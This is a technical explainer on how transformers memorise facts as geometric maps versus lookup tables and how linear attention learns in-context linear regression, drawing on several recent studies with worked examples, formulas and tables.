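An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A symmetric matrix such as A is the sum of the outer products of its eigenvectors (each of length 1) with themselves, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of A are √2, 0 and −√2, and the eigenvector for the largest, called the top eigenvector, is (0.5, 0.707, 0.5).

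A model that keeps only the top eigenvector of each chain needs just two dimensions. The embeddings of a, b and c are (0.595, 0), (0.841, 0) and (0.595, 0), and those of d, e and f have the same numbers in the second position. Their dot products give the scores in the last column.

| Pair | Linked in training? | Lookup table | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| a and c | No | 0 | 0.35 |
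| a and d | No | 0 | 0 |
| b and itself | No | 0 | 0.71 |

Although a and c never occur together in training, the map gives them a score of 0.35 because both are linked to b. It gives a and d a score of zero. The lookup table does not distinguish between these two pairs.

On a path-star graph, this arrangement makes the hard first step easy. If all the nodes on an arm have similar embeddings, the model only has to find the neighbour of the root that best matches the leaf, instead of working through a chain of lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that, in their trained models, the embedding of each leaf was closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms, even on arms left out of the path-finding examples.

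The map that allows this inference is less exact than the lookup table. In the table, the real link a–b scores 1 more than the missing link a–c, but in the map it scores only 0.15 more. When the prompt is b, the map wrongly gives b itself the highest score. The model could correct these errors by adding the eigenvector (0.5, −0.707, 0.5) with its eigenvalue of −√2. This would bring a–b back to 1 and reduce a–c and b–b to 0, but the scores would no longer show that a and c belong together.

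Trained networks often keep some of these negative directions, which lower the loss by stopping a node from predicting itself. A model that only takes dot products between embeddings cannot express them, but a model with a layer in between can. Neighbouring nodes have opposite signs along such a direction, so plots of the embeddings zigzag. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added a link from each node to itself, the zigzags mostly disappeared. They still count the zigzagging arrangement as geometric, because the broader structure remains in other dimensions of the embeddings.

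Facts stored as a map depend on one another, unlike records in a database. Adding the link c–d would join the two chains and change the top eigenvector for all six nodes. The researchers expect this dependence to make individual facts harder to edit or delete. The map also contains relations that were not in the training data. When the model uses the map to find an unseen path, it is reasoning by this report's definition, because it works out a new answer from links it has memorised. However, most of the computation happens during training, and answering the prompt then takes only a search for the closest match, much like a lookup.

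### Why the usual explanations fail

A lookup table and a map can both fit the links perfectly, so the training data alone do not determine which one gradient descent produces. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four possible reasons why the map forms.

The leaf and the first node of each arm still ended up close together when the researchers trained a transformer only on single links. This training left out the path-finding examples, which might have encouraged the arrangement because they reward knowledge of distant relations. The pattern was even stronger in Mamba than in the transformer. The researchers then trained the link-only transformer on the first step of some paths, and it reached high accuracy on unseen paths. Further training soon damaged this accuracy, but the model had evidently learned a useful arrangement from the links alone.

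A shortage of space is also unlikely to have ruled out a lookup table. According to the capacity results, a layer with 384 dimensions can store on the order of 384², or about 147,000, associations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the models had 12 layers. The direct evidence comes from much smaller graphs, including a 15-node cycle and a 4 × 4 grid. When the researchers froze the embeddings and trained one layer between them, which forces the model to use a lookup table, it learned all the links. When they let the embeddings change, the same setup produced a map. On the cycle, a model with 512 dimensions did so even without weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

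Gradient descent could find the lookup table in fewer steps than the map, so speed does not explain why models ended up with a map. In wide models with frozen embeddings, the table formed in about 2 steps on all the tiny graphs, as the one-step argument for outer products predicts. The map took about 100 steps on the tiny path-star graph and about 200 in other runs. The comparison is inexact, because the two-step result used a large step size at which no map formed, and in narrower models the table could take around 500 smaller steps.

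The last candidate explanation is compactness, because many theories of generalisation assume that training favours compact solutions. For a path-star graph, however, the map is no shorter than a table of the links. The links between arbitrarily named nodes follow no rule that would let a model leave any of them out. A table needs about log |V| bits per link, where |V| is the number of nodes. For a graph with 10,000 arms and 5 nodes on each, that is about 16 bits. By the researchers' rough formula, a compact map of the same graph needs about log d × log ℓ bits per node, or about 34 bits, where d is the number of arms and ℓ is the path length including the root. These figures can be compared directly because the graph has almost equal numbers of nodes and links.

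They also compared the sizes of the weights and found little difference. Storing every link in both directions can double the number of bits the table needs, which would give the map a small advantage. On the tiny graphs, though, maps formed even when the training data contained each link in only one direction.

These tests rule out the simplest versions of the four explanations. The map might still be simpler by a less obvious measure, such as how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave this possibility open.

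### Where the map comes from

To study the map in a model that could not use a lookup table instead, the researchers removed everything between the embeddings. This leaves a simple form of Node2Vec, a method for representing the nodes of a graph as vectors. The model scores each pair of nodes by the dot product of their embeddings and trains on single links with the usual loss for language models.

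Let V be the matrix with one embedding in each row. Each step of gradient descent changes it by

$$\Delta V=\eta\,CV,\qquad C=(D^{-1}A-P)+(D^{-1}A-P)^{\top},$$

where η is the step size and A is the adjacency matrix. D is the diagonal matrix that records how many neighbours each node has, so D⁻¹A gives the correct probabilities, shared equally among a node's neighbours. P holds the probabilities that the model currently gives. C therefore measures the model's error, and training stops when CV is zero.

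At the start, the embeddings are random and nearly orthogonal. If they are also long enough, almost all of each node's probability is on the node itself, so P is close to the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of C are then zero or negative. Each step multiplies the part of V along an eigenvector by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so the parts with the most negative eigenvalues shrink fastest.

On a cycle of 15 nodes, the eigenvectors are waves around the loop. The smoothest waves, which rise and fall once, have an eigenvalue of −0.17, while the most jagged, which change sign at almost every node, have an eigenvalue of −3.96. If C kept its initial value, 1,000 steps of size 0.01 would leave about 18% of the smoothest waves and almost nothing of the most jagged.

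In practice C changes as well. As the jagged waves disappear, the embeddings of neighbouring nodes become more similar, and the model moves probability from each node to its neighbours. The eigenvalues for the smoothest waves rise to zero, which stops those waves from shrinking further. One sine wave and one cosine wave remain, and together they place the 15 nodes around a circle, using only two of the 100 available dimensions.

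This preference for the top eigenvectors is called spectral bias, and it explains how training on single links can give a model information about distant nodes. Multiplying A by itself counts the two-step routes between each pair of nodes, and higher powers count longer routes. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues increasingly dominate as the power rises, so a model that keeps them also keeps the large-scale structure of the graph. Earlier theories of such embeddings mostly assumed that the model had too few dimensions, a penalty on its weights or training on longer routes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found the bias without any of these conditions.

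The researchers have not yet proved their account, because it assumes that the eigenvectors stay nearly the same throughout training, which they observed but could not derive. They also warn that very long training could make all the embeddings alike.

A larger gap is that the Node2Vec-style model's behaviour does not explain why a transformer, which could form either a lookup table or a map, would form the map. That simpler model has no separate matrix for storing links, so it cannot form an ordinary lookup table. The researchers conjecture that transformers have the same spectral bias but mix the map with some associative memory, which would explain why their maps are less orderly than the simpler model's.

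### When a map does not form

Training conditions can change the outcome even on the same graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network on the 15-node cycle with two initialisation scales for the embeddings. Starting values of about 0.02, which are typical for language models, produced a map, while values of about 1, combined with a very small step size, produced a pure lookup table. Larger steps or strong weight decay moved the result back towards a map.

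How closely the model's arrangement of facts matches the graph also depends on the graph's shape. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of 60 nodes until they had memorised the links almost perfectly. They then ranked pairs of nodes by their distance in the graph and by the distance between their vectors in the model's last layer. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement, was about 0.04 for chains and cycles, 0.33 for graphs in which every node had three neighbours, and 0.63 for small-world graphs. In a small-world graph, most links join nodes that are close together around a ring, and a few random links cross it.

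This correlation is a poor test for the cycle because the links ran in one direction. The node just behind another counted as 59 steps away, although it would be close by on any circular map. Chains do not have this problem, but they scored no better. The result also held when the models learned from eight-node walks instead of single links, and chains and cycles still scored far below the other graphs when the links ran in both directions.

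Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry. If many nodes play interchangeable roles, many arrangements of the embeddings fit the links equally well, and nothing favours the one that matches distances in the graph. Their own data suggest symmetry is not the main factor. A regular ring in which each node links to its four nearest neighbours is just as symmetrical as a simple cycle, yet it reached a correlation of 0.56. Adding random links raised this only slightly, to just over 0.63. Shared neighbours seem more important. Adjacent nodes on the regular ring have neighbours in common, so they need similar predictions, whereas no two nodes on a one-way chain have the same successor.

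This does not fully reconcile the two studies, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues found maps on small cycles. The experiments used different graph sizes, networks, training settings and measures. A zigzagging map, which puts adjacent nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, would score badly on a measure of distance but still contain the graph's structure. Reddy and colleagues limit their conclusions to the measures they used, but their results show that perfect memorisation need not produce a map of distances.

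The results on large path-star graphs also have limits. The model had to see each link in both directions. It failed with forward links alone, probably because of the reversal curse, although one direction was enough to produce a map on the tiny graphs. On a harder graph, whose arms branch at every node, the transformer did better than chance but struggled when the test paths lay in branches absent from the path-finding examples. All the nodes were single tokens with arbitrary names, whereas text describes the same person or place in many ways. Other researchers have reported mixed results on natural-language questions that require a model to combine two facts from its weights.

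### Separate and merged weight matrices

Another line of work explains how a model makes inferences that were not in the training data by how its weights are factorised, or split into matrices that are multiplied together. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts in its weights with no supporting information in the prompt. Suppose the training data give everyone's home city but only some people's language. If the people in Paris whose language is known all speak French, the model may infer that a new resident of Paris speaks French too.

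In attention, an output matrix follows the value matrix and turns the result into a contribution to the answer. The two matrices multiply each other, so theorists often merge them into one. This does not change what the model can compute if the separate matrices are large enough. Huang and colleagues compared the two versions in a one-layer linear-attention model. The data contained 80 people in 20 groups of four, and each group had its own city and language. The model saw everyone's city, but the language of only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices gave the right language for the other 60 people.

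The difference comes from how gradient descent chooses among weights that fit the data. With the usual loss, training keeps increasing the margins between right and wrong answers, and the weights gradually approach the direction that achieves a given margin with the smallest total size. For a merged matrix W, the size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For separate matrices, training minimises the sum of the squared entries in both. This is equivalent to minimising the nuclear norm of their product:

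$$\|W\|_*=\min_{W_OW_V^{\top}=W}\tfrac12\left(\|W_O\|_F^2+\|W_V\|_F^2\right).$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in it. It tends to be small when a few patterns account for the whole matrix.

A two-by-two example shows the effect. Let the rows stand for Anna and Ben, and the columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". Training fixes every entry except Ben's language:

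$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum of squared entries is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so a merged matrix leaves Ben unconnected to French. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, where both rows follow the same pattern. Separate matrices therefore set x to 1. The real problem constrains margins instead of fixing individual entries, but the same bias applies.

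Huang and colleagues proved that, with fixed attention and some regularity conditions, the separate version gets the unseen answers right. If the margins in training are at least 1, the margin on an unseen answer is at least the smaller of 1 and √(m_train/m_test), where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people in each group with and without a known language. With one known and three unknown, this lower bound is about 0.58. In the merged version, the right language has no advantage over the others. Under the initialisation they analysed, the merged version still does no better than guessing when the attention weights are trained too.

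Many theoretical studies of training use a merged matrix for convenience, including Zhu and colleagues' proofs about the reversal curse and chains of facts. These results suggest that when a model in such a study fails to draw an inference, the simplification may be part of the cause.

The nuclear norm probably doesn't fully explain geometric memory. In the example above, training leaves an entry blank, and the norm determines how the model fills it. When a model memorises the links of a graph, the data cover every link, so there is no comparable blank to fill. Noroozizadeh and colleagues make this objection, but they accept that a less direct version of the effect could still apply.

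The preference for shared patterns applies whether or not a connection is real. If the few people in the training data who live in Paris happen to program in Java, the same mathematics leads the model to infer that everyone in Paris does. To test this, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about fictitious people. Each experiment had five possible facts, such as cities, and five possible conclusions, such as languages. The models saw the conclusion for only 20% of the people. The researchers then ranked all ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the top rank, and recorded the average rank of the answer that followed the training pattern.

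| Association | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

Every model learned the real association easily, probably because it agreed with what they had already learned. The best results for the invented associations were nearly as strong, and as few as four examples of each pairing could be enough. But a model that recognised the right type of answer and guessed among the five options would have an average rank of 2. By that standard, some of the models barely learned the profession and colour pairings, and Qwen-2-7B did not learn to pair cities with the wrong languages at all. The experiments confirm that large models make false inferences, but they did not compare separate and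 merged matrices in those models, so the evidence for the proposed cause comes only from the one-layer model.

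## How linear attention learns to fit a new rule from a prompt

Facts stored in a model's weights, even those arranged as a map, are about items in its training data. In-context learning is a harder test of the view that a transformer works like a database, because a prompt can present a rule that appeared nowhere in that data. Researchers often study in-context learning with a small problem, in-context linear regression, where they can calculate what attention learns and when.

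### The task and the one-layer model

Each prompt is built from a different vector w, which is not shown to the model. The prompt lists N example pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of D numbers and y is the dot product w·x. It ends with a query x_q, and the model has to output w·x_q. If w = (2, −1), the rule is to double the first number and subtract the second, so the right answer for the query (1, 3) is −1. Because w changes with each prompt, the model has to infer the rule from the example pairs.

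In the usual setup, the entries of w are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The inputs x also come from a normal distribution with mean 0. Its covariance matrix Λ gives how much each entry of x varies and how the entries vary together. If Λ is the identity matrix, the inputs are called white.

The model is a single layer of linear attention. Each position in the prompt holds one input and its label, with 0 in place of the query's missing label. The layer compares the query with example n by computing x_nᵀUx_q, where the matrix U is the product of the key and query matrices. It multiplies this score by the example's value, which is its label y_n times a learned number v, and averages over the examples:

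$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}v\,y_n\,x_n^{\top}Ux_q=v\,\beta^{\top}Ux_q,\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_nx_n.$$

The vector β is the prompt's input-output correlation, and it contains everything the layer uses from the example pairs. An attention layer has other weights that could affect the answer, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* that if these weights start at zero, they stay at zero throughout training on this task. A layer usually has several heads, which do the same calculation with different weights and add their results. The prediction is then βᵀMx_q, where M is the sum of each head's v times U.

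A prompt with four examples shows how this can work. Suppose that M is the identity matrix and the query is (1, 3).

| Example x | Dot product with the query | Label if w = (2, −1) | Label if w = (0.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | 3 | −3.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | −3 | 3.5 |
| (−1, −1) | −4 | −1 | −4.5 |

The layer multiplies each label by the dot product in its row and averages the four results. This gives −1 for the first rule and 12.5 for the second, both exactly right. In general, β equals Λ̂w, where Λ̂ is the covariance of the inputs in the prompt. These four inputs are balanced so that Λ̂ is the identity matrix, which makes β equal to w.

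### A gradient step inside the layer

The same formula describes a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, considered a program that fits a linear model, Wx, to the pairs in the prompt by reducing the squared error

$$L(W)=\frac1{2N}\sum_n (Wx_n-y_n)^2.$$

If W starts at zero, the first step of size η changes it to ηβᵀ, and the fitted model predicts ηβ·x_q for the query. A linear attention layer gives the same prediction if M is η times the identity matrix. On this reading, the layer trains a small linear model while it processes the prompt, without changing its own weights. The small model disappears afterwards.

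Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training produces these weights. They trained a single layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, using new rules at every step so that the model never saw the same task twice. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size, and blending its weights with the ones they had worked out by hand did not change the loss. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that one such step is the best strategy available to a single linear-attention layer. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models arises in a similar way, but expected their results to explain only a limited part of it.

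They contrast this mechanism with those based on associative memory, but the two are closely related. The step builds a sum of outer products, as gradient descent does when it stores facts. Overlap between keys causes errors in recalling facts, but in regression, overlap between the query and the examples lets the layer answer a query that is not in the prompt.

### Merged weights: one sudden drop

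Gradient descent trains the layer's weights, and the trained layer itself imitates a step of gradient descent. Zhang, Singh and colleagues worked out how the training leads to this behavior. They began with a version in which training adjusts U directly instead of the separate key and query matrices.

They first rewrote the layer as a more familiar kind of network. Multiply every entry of β by every entry of the query and list the D² products in a vector z. In two dimensions this gives

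$$z=(\beta_1x_1,\ \beta_1x_2,\ \beta_2x_1,\ \beta_2x_2),$$

where x₁ and x₂ are the entries of the query. The layer's prediction is a weighted sum of these products, aᵀBz. Each row of the matrix B contains one head's U written out as a list, and the vector a contains the heads' values of v. This is a two-layer linear network, meaning that it has two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. The features in z are cubic, because each multiplies a label, an example input and an entry of the query. With white inputs and long prompts, the right weights for the four products above are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The equivalence is exact, so both models follow the same course in training if they start from the same weights.

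Training stops wherever the gradient is zero, which happens at two sets of weights, called fixed points. At one set all the weights are zero, and at the other the loss is as low as it can go. The first is unstable, because any small disturbance eventually grows. But it grows slowly at first. The two layers multiply each other, so the gradient for each is proportional to the size of the other, and both are tiny if training starts near zero. The loss therefore stays on a plateau, which lasts for a time of about

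$$\frac{\tau}{\|\Lambda^2\|_F}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}},$$

where w_init is the initialisation scale and τ sets the unit of time. Because the weights grow exponentially during the plateau, making them ten times smaller at the start only adds a fixed amount to its length.

For white inputs and very small starting weights, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the whole course of training. The prediction at time t is σ(t)β·x_q, where

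$$\sigma(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt D\,t/\tau}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt D\,t/\tau}-1\right)+\sqrt D/w_{\text{init}}^2}.$$

σ follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. With two-dimensional inputs, 30 examples in each prompt and w_init = 0.01, σ takes 2.6 units of time to reach 10% of its final value and only another 1.6 to reach 90%. Making the initial weights a tenth as large delays the rise by 1.6 units but does not change its shape. The loss plateaus for a long time, then drops abruptly once. Researchers have also seen this pattern when transformers form induction heads.

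The solution also rules out an early stage of memorising individual rules. Throughout training, the model treats all values of w alike, and only the factor in front of β·x_q changes. Memorising a particular w would not lower the loss, because every prompt has a new w and the average w is zero. The result can change if the model trains on a finite set of tasks.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) analyses a similar layer in which the value weights are fixed and training adjusts a single matrix. If the vector m lists the entries of that matrix, gradient flow becomes the linear equation dm/dt = b − Am, where A and b depend only on the training data. The entries start changing immediately, even from zero, and their distance from the final solution shrinks exponentially. The comparison suggests that the plateau occurs because the trained weights multiply one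 another, not because regression itself is difficult.

### Separate weights: one component at a time

Real transformers have separate key and query matrices. In the simplest version of this arrangement, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and the prediction is

$$\hat y=\sum_i v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q),$$

where the sum runs over the heads. Each head picks out one direction in the correlation and one in the query. With at least D heads, this model can compute everything the merged version can, but it learns in a different way.

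The relevant directions are the principal components of the inputs, which are the eigenvectors of Λ. Each component's eigenvalue λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. For inputs with D dimensions, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found 2^D fixed points at which the model computes different functions, one for every subset of the components. That makes 16 in four dimensions and more than a million in 20. When the weights start small, training passes close to only D + 1 of them, because the model learns the components one at a time, from largest variance to smallest.

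The order follows from how fast a head can grow. Early in a plateau, the weights in the next head to grow line up with a single component, and the size v of the head's value weight follows τ dv/dt ≈ λ²v². The plateau therefore lasts about τ/(λ²v₀), where v₀ is the size at the start of the plateau, so high-variance components grow first. The starting weights also affect the plateau's length more than in the merged version. If they are ten times smaller, the first plateau lasts ten times as long.

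Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested the theory by training a layer with four heads on four-dimensional inputs, with 31 examples in each prompt. The variances of the four components were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When the model has learned the first m components, the loss should be

$$L_m=\operatorname{tr}\Lambda-\sum_{d=1}^{m}\lambda_d\left(1+\frac{1+\operatorname{tr}\Lambda/\lambda_d}{N}\right)^{-1},$$

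where tr Λ is the sum of all the variances, here 1. The formula gives these values:

| Components learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

In six runs from different random starting weights, the loss fell in four abrupt drops, and its plateaus were close to the predicted values. At each drop, the key weights in one head aligned with the next component. The later plateaus tended to last longer, and their timing varied more between runs.

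If training stops on a plateau, the model performs principal component regression, which fits a rule using only the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose the first of two input numbers varies more and the model has learned only that component. Apart from a small correction for prompt length, it answers the query (1, 3) with 2 when w = (2, −1), where the right answer is −1, and with 0.5 when w = (0.5, 4), where the right answer is 12.5. The half-trained layer applies the same part of every rule, whereas a database with half its records loaded would return some rules in full and lack the others.

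The number of plateaus depends on how many key-query pairs each head has. With eight-dimensional inputs, heads with one pair produced eight plateaus, heads with two pairs produced four clear ones, and heads with four pairs produced two. All the pairs in a head share one value weight, so once the first pair has made that weight grow, the others have larger gradients and learn quickly. The plateaus also depend on small starting weights. With the largest starting weights that Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning.

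When the main simulations were repeated with softmax attention, the merged version again had one abrupt drop in loss, and the separate version had several, with slower learning in between. These checks compared loss curves, so they do not show that the softmax models also performed principal component regression at each stage.

Softmax and linear attention can be expected to behave somewhat similarly, because they give the same result when the inputs are normally distributed and the prompt is very long. In that case, averaging the inputs with softmax weights e^(u·x) gives Λu. Setting u = Ux_q makes the softmax average of the labels wᵀΛUx_q, and linear attention gives the same value because β approaches Λw. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this kind of correspondence to compare the training of softmax attention on finite prompts with that of linear attention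 on infinite ones. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives practical reasons for using linear attention as a stand-in for softmax attention. On linear regression, one linear head does at least as well as two softmax heads, and the two kinds of model share some training difficulties, such as occasional very large random errors in the gradient. But models can share these difficulties without learning the same procedure.

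### What the trained weights contain

The merged and separate versions reach the same solution if training continues long enough:

$$\hat y=\beta^{\top}\left(\Lambda+\frac{\Lambda+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)I}{N}\right)^{-1}x_q.$$

In a long prompt, β is close to Λw, and the inverse matrix cancels Λ. For instance, if the first input number has a variance of 4, the first entry of β is four times too large, so the stored matrix divides it by 4. The terms divided by N shrink the answers slightly, which reduces the average squared error because the correlation β is unreliable in short prompts. With w = (2, −1), white inputs and 30 random examples, each entry of β is typically off by about 0.5.

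For white inputs in two dimensions with 30 examples, the matrix in brackets is (1 + (1 + 2)/30)I, or 1.1I, so the layer computes β·x_q/1.1. In the idealised case where the correlation equals w exactly, as it did for the four balanced examples, the answer to the query (1, 3) is −1/1.1, or about −0.91, when w = (2, −1). When w = (0.5, 4), the same frozen weights give 12.5/1.1, or about 11.36. The two prompts can have the same inputs and differ only in their labels.

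The weights store neither vector. The trained matrix M has 0.91 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere, whatever rule the prompt contains. These values depend on the covariance of the training inputs, the length of the training prompts, and the assumption that the hidden vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, but not on any particular hidden vector.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) had already proved, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, that training can reach this solution in a layer with one head and merged weights. They showed that gradient flow reaches the lowest point of the loss surface from a suitable random start, provided the starting weights are not too large. This holds even though the surface is not convex, which means gradient descent could in principle get stuck before reaching that point.

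They also calculated that the remaining error has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another that shrinks in proportion to 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts. A longer test prompt cannot remove the second part. Even with a million examples at test time, a layer trained on prompts of 30 examples would divide by 1.1 and output −0.91 instead of −1.

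Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule, has no such error when the labels are exact. It replaces the stored matrix with the inverse of Λ̂, calculated from the current prompt's inputs. In two dimensions, it recovers w exactly from two examples if their inputs do not lie on the same line through zero. The trained layer uses a matrix learned from the training inputs, so it approximates least squares only when the prompt's inputs have statistics similar to theirs.

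### When the inputs change

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett worked out which changes the layer can handle. It still works when w is unusual. If w is a hundred times larger than in training, the correlation and the answer both become a hundred times larger, as they should. Random noise in the labels averages out in a long prompt, and an unusually large query doesn't cause problems either.

Changing the scale of the example inputs causes errors. Suppose we double the four balanced inputs but keep the rule w = (2, −1) and the query (1, 3). The labels double too, so each product of a label and an input becomes four times larger. The correlation is now (8, −4), and the layer outputs −4/1.1, or about −3.64, although the right answer is still −1. In general, multiplying the example inputs by c multiplies the layer's output by c², while the least squares prediction stays the same.

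*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the error under any change in the input covariance. For a layer trained on white inputs with very long prompts and no noise, the formula reduces to λ(1 − λ)² for each component, where λ is the component's variance at test time. If the examples and the query are all twice as large as in training, λ is 4 and the squared error is 36 per component, compared with 4 for a model that always answers 0.

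More varied training does not solve the problem. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett considered training prompts whose input variance, λ, differed from prompt to prompt and was drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Each variance needs a different matrix M, but the layer has only one. With long prompts, training produces an M that multiplies the correlation by the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which is 2/6. Predictions are then correct for inputs with a variance of 3, but only a third of the right value for inputs with a variance of 1. The average prediction over new prompts from the same mixture is also a third of the right value. This is a limit on what a single linear layer can express, since gradient flow does find the lowest loss the layer can reach.

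Larger models do better, as Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found when they trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on 20-dimensional inputs. Even when all the training inputs had the same covariance, the models handled prompts with a moderately different covariance, but they failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied covariances improved the results, though the models still did not match least squares at nine times the variance. Their errors also rose sharply when test prompts were longer than those in training. The researchers suspected that GPT-2's position embeddings were the cause, because training never updates the embeddings for positions it doesn't reach.

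Full transformers can also fail where linear attention does not. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to fit polynomials from examples. During training, the inputs and the polynomials' coefficients all lay between −1 and 1. The researchers then widened the range of the coefficients and left the inputs alone. For straight lines, the mean squared errors were as follows:

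| Largest coefficient | Transformer | Kernel smoothing | Polynomial kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 0.000009 | 0.023 | 0.000022 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.000094 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.00021 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 2.75 | 0.0023 |

Least squares remained exact throughout. Some increase in error is natural, because a tenfold increase in the coefficients multiplies the squares of the right answers by 100, but the transformer's error grew about three million times. It was then not much better than always answering 0, which would give an error of about 44. Kernel smoothing, which Shalizi's notebook identifies with attention, was much less accurate than the transformer in the training range but more accurate far outside it. The transformer therefore did not behave like least squares or any of the kernel methods in the comparison.

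Naim and colleagues identify two causes. Transformers usually rescale the final vector before turning it into an answer, which limits how large the answer can be. Attention can also concentrate on a few of the examples when the numbers are unfamiliar. Training a model without the final rescaling removed the limit, but the error still rose sharply. Longer training, a wider training range and rescaling the labels in each prompt did not fix the problem either. The one-layer theory does not predict this failure because its simplified model lacks the final rescaling and softmax.

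### Does "retrieving a program" describe the result?

The trained layer resembles a soft database lookup, but its weights on the examples can be negative and need not add up to one. In the four-example prompt for w = (0.5, 4), the largest label is 4.5, but the layer's output is 11.36. A weighted average of the labels cannot exceed 4.5, so the layer is not interpolating between the examples in the ordinary sense.

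Chollet's idea of stored programs fits better. The layer's weights contain a procedure for linear regression, and the prompt supplies the data. When the rule is nonlinear, the layer behaves as if it had a fixed stock of programs and applied the nearest one. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett showed that its predictions approach those of the best linear rule for the data as the prompt gets longer.

*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) makes the limit more precise for labels that are a nonlinear function of w·x. Linear attention can extract only the linear part of that function, and the rest acts as noise. Suppose w has length 1, the inputs are white and y = (w·x)³. The average of yx is then 3w, so the layer learns something useful about w from the prompt. If y = (w·x)² instead, the contributions from x and −x cancel and the average is zero, so a longer prompt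 does not help even though the labels follow an exact rule.

However, calling this "retrieving" adds little, because the layer has only one program and the prompt does not select it from a collection. The layer just calculates the correlation and applies the matrix to it. A more informative description is that the layer runs an approximate regression that works only for inputs like those in training, which also lets us predict which prompts it will fail on.

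The layer fits only some of the earlier predictions about databases. Training on additional prompts with a different input variance would change its answers to all prompts, so its contents are not independent records. It also answers prompts whose rules were not in its training, so its answers were not all stored in advance. The third prediction, that training history does not affect the result, partly holds. The merged and separate versions learn in different ways but end with the same procedure, although stopping the separate version early leaves a different one.

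By the operational definition, the trained layer reasons about linear rules as long as the inputs resemble those in training, because it computes correct answers, up to a small error, for rules it has never seen. The strongest objection is that the designers supplied much of the procedure. A linear attention layer with its unused weights at zero calculates the correlation β even before training. Gradient descent only has to find the D² numbers in M, which amount to a single scaling factor when the inputs are white. The result is therefore good evidence that training can store a reusable procedure instead of a list of answers, but weaker evidence that it can discover a procedure the network's design does not already favour.

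## When a model memorises its training tasks and when it can handle new ones

In the regression experiments described so far, almost every training prompt came from a new rule, so memorising rules did not help the model. But most training data contain a limited number of tasks, and many prompts share the same task. Memorising those tasks lowers the training loss but can make the model worse at every other task.

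### Two ways to use the same prompt

Suppose each input is a single number and the training data contain only two rules, w = +1 and w = −1. The labels include random noise with variance 1. A test prompt comes from a new rule, w = 0.5, and every example in it happens to have x = 1 and y = 0.5.

A model that has memorised the two training rules can use the examples to calculate the probability of each, then average the rules weighted by those probabilities. Each example is e (about 2.7) times as likely under w = +1 as under w = −1, so after N examples the estimate of w is tanh(0.5N). Ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights, assumes that w could be any number, with values near zero more likely, and gives an estimate of 0.5N/(N + 1).

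| Examples in the prompt | Memorising estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.45 |

The memorising estimator is closer to 0.5 after one example, but its error grows with more examples. After ten, it assigns +1 about 22,000 times the probability of −1, because it cannot represent a rule between them.

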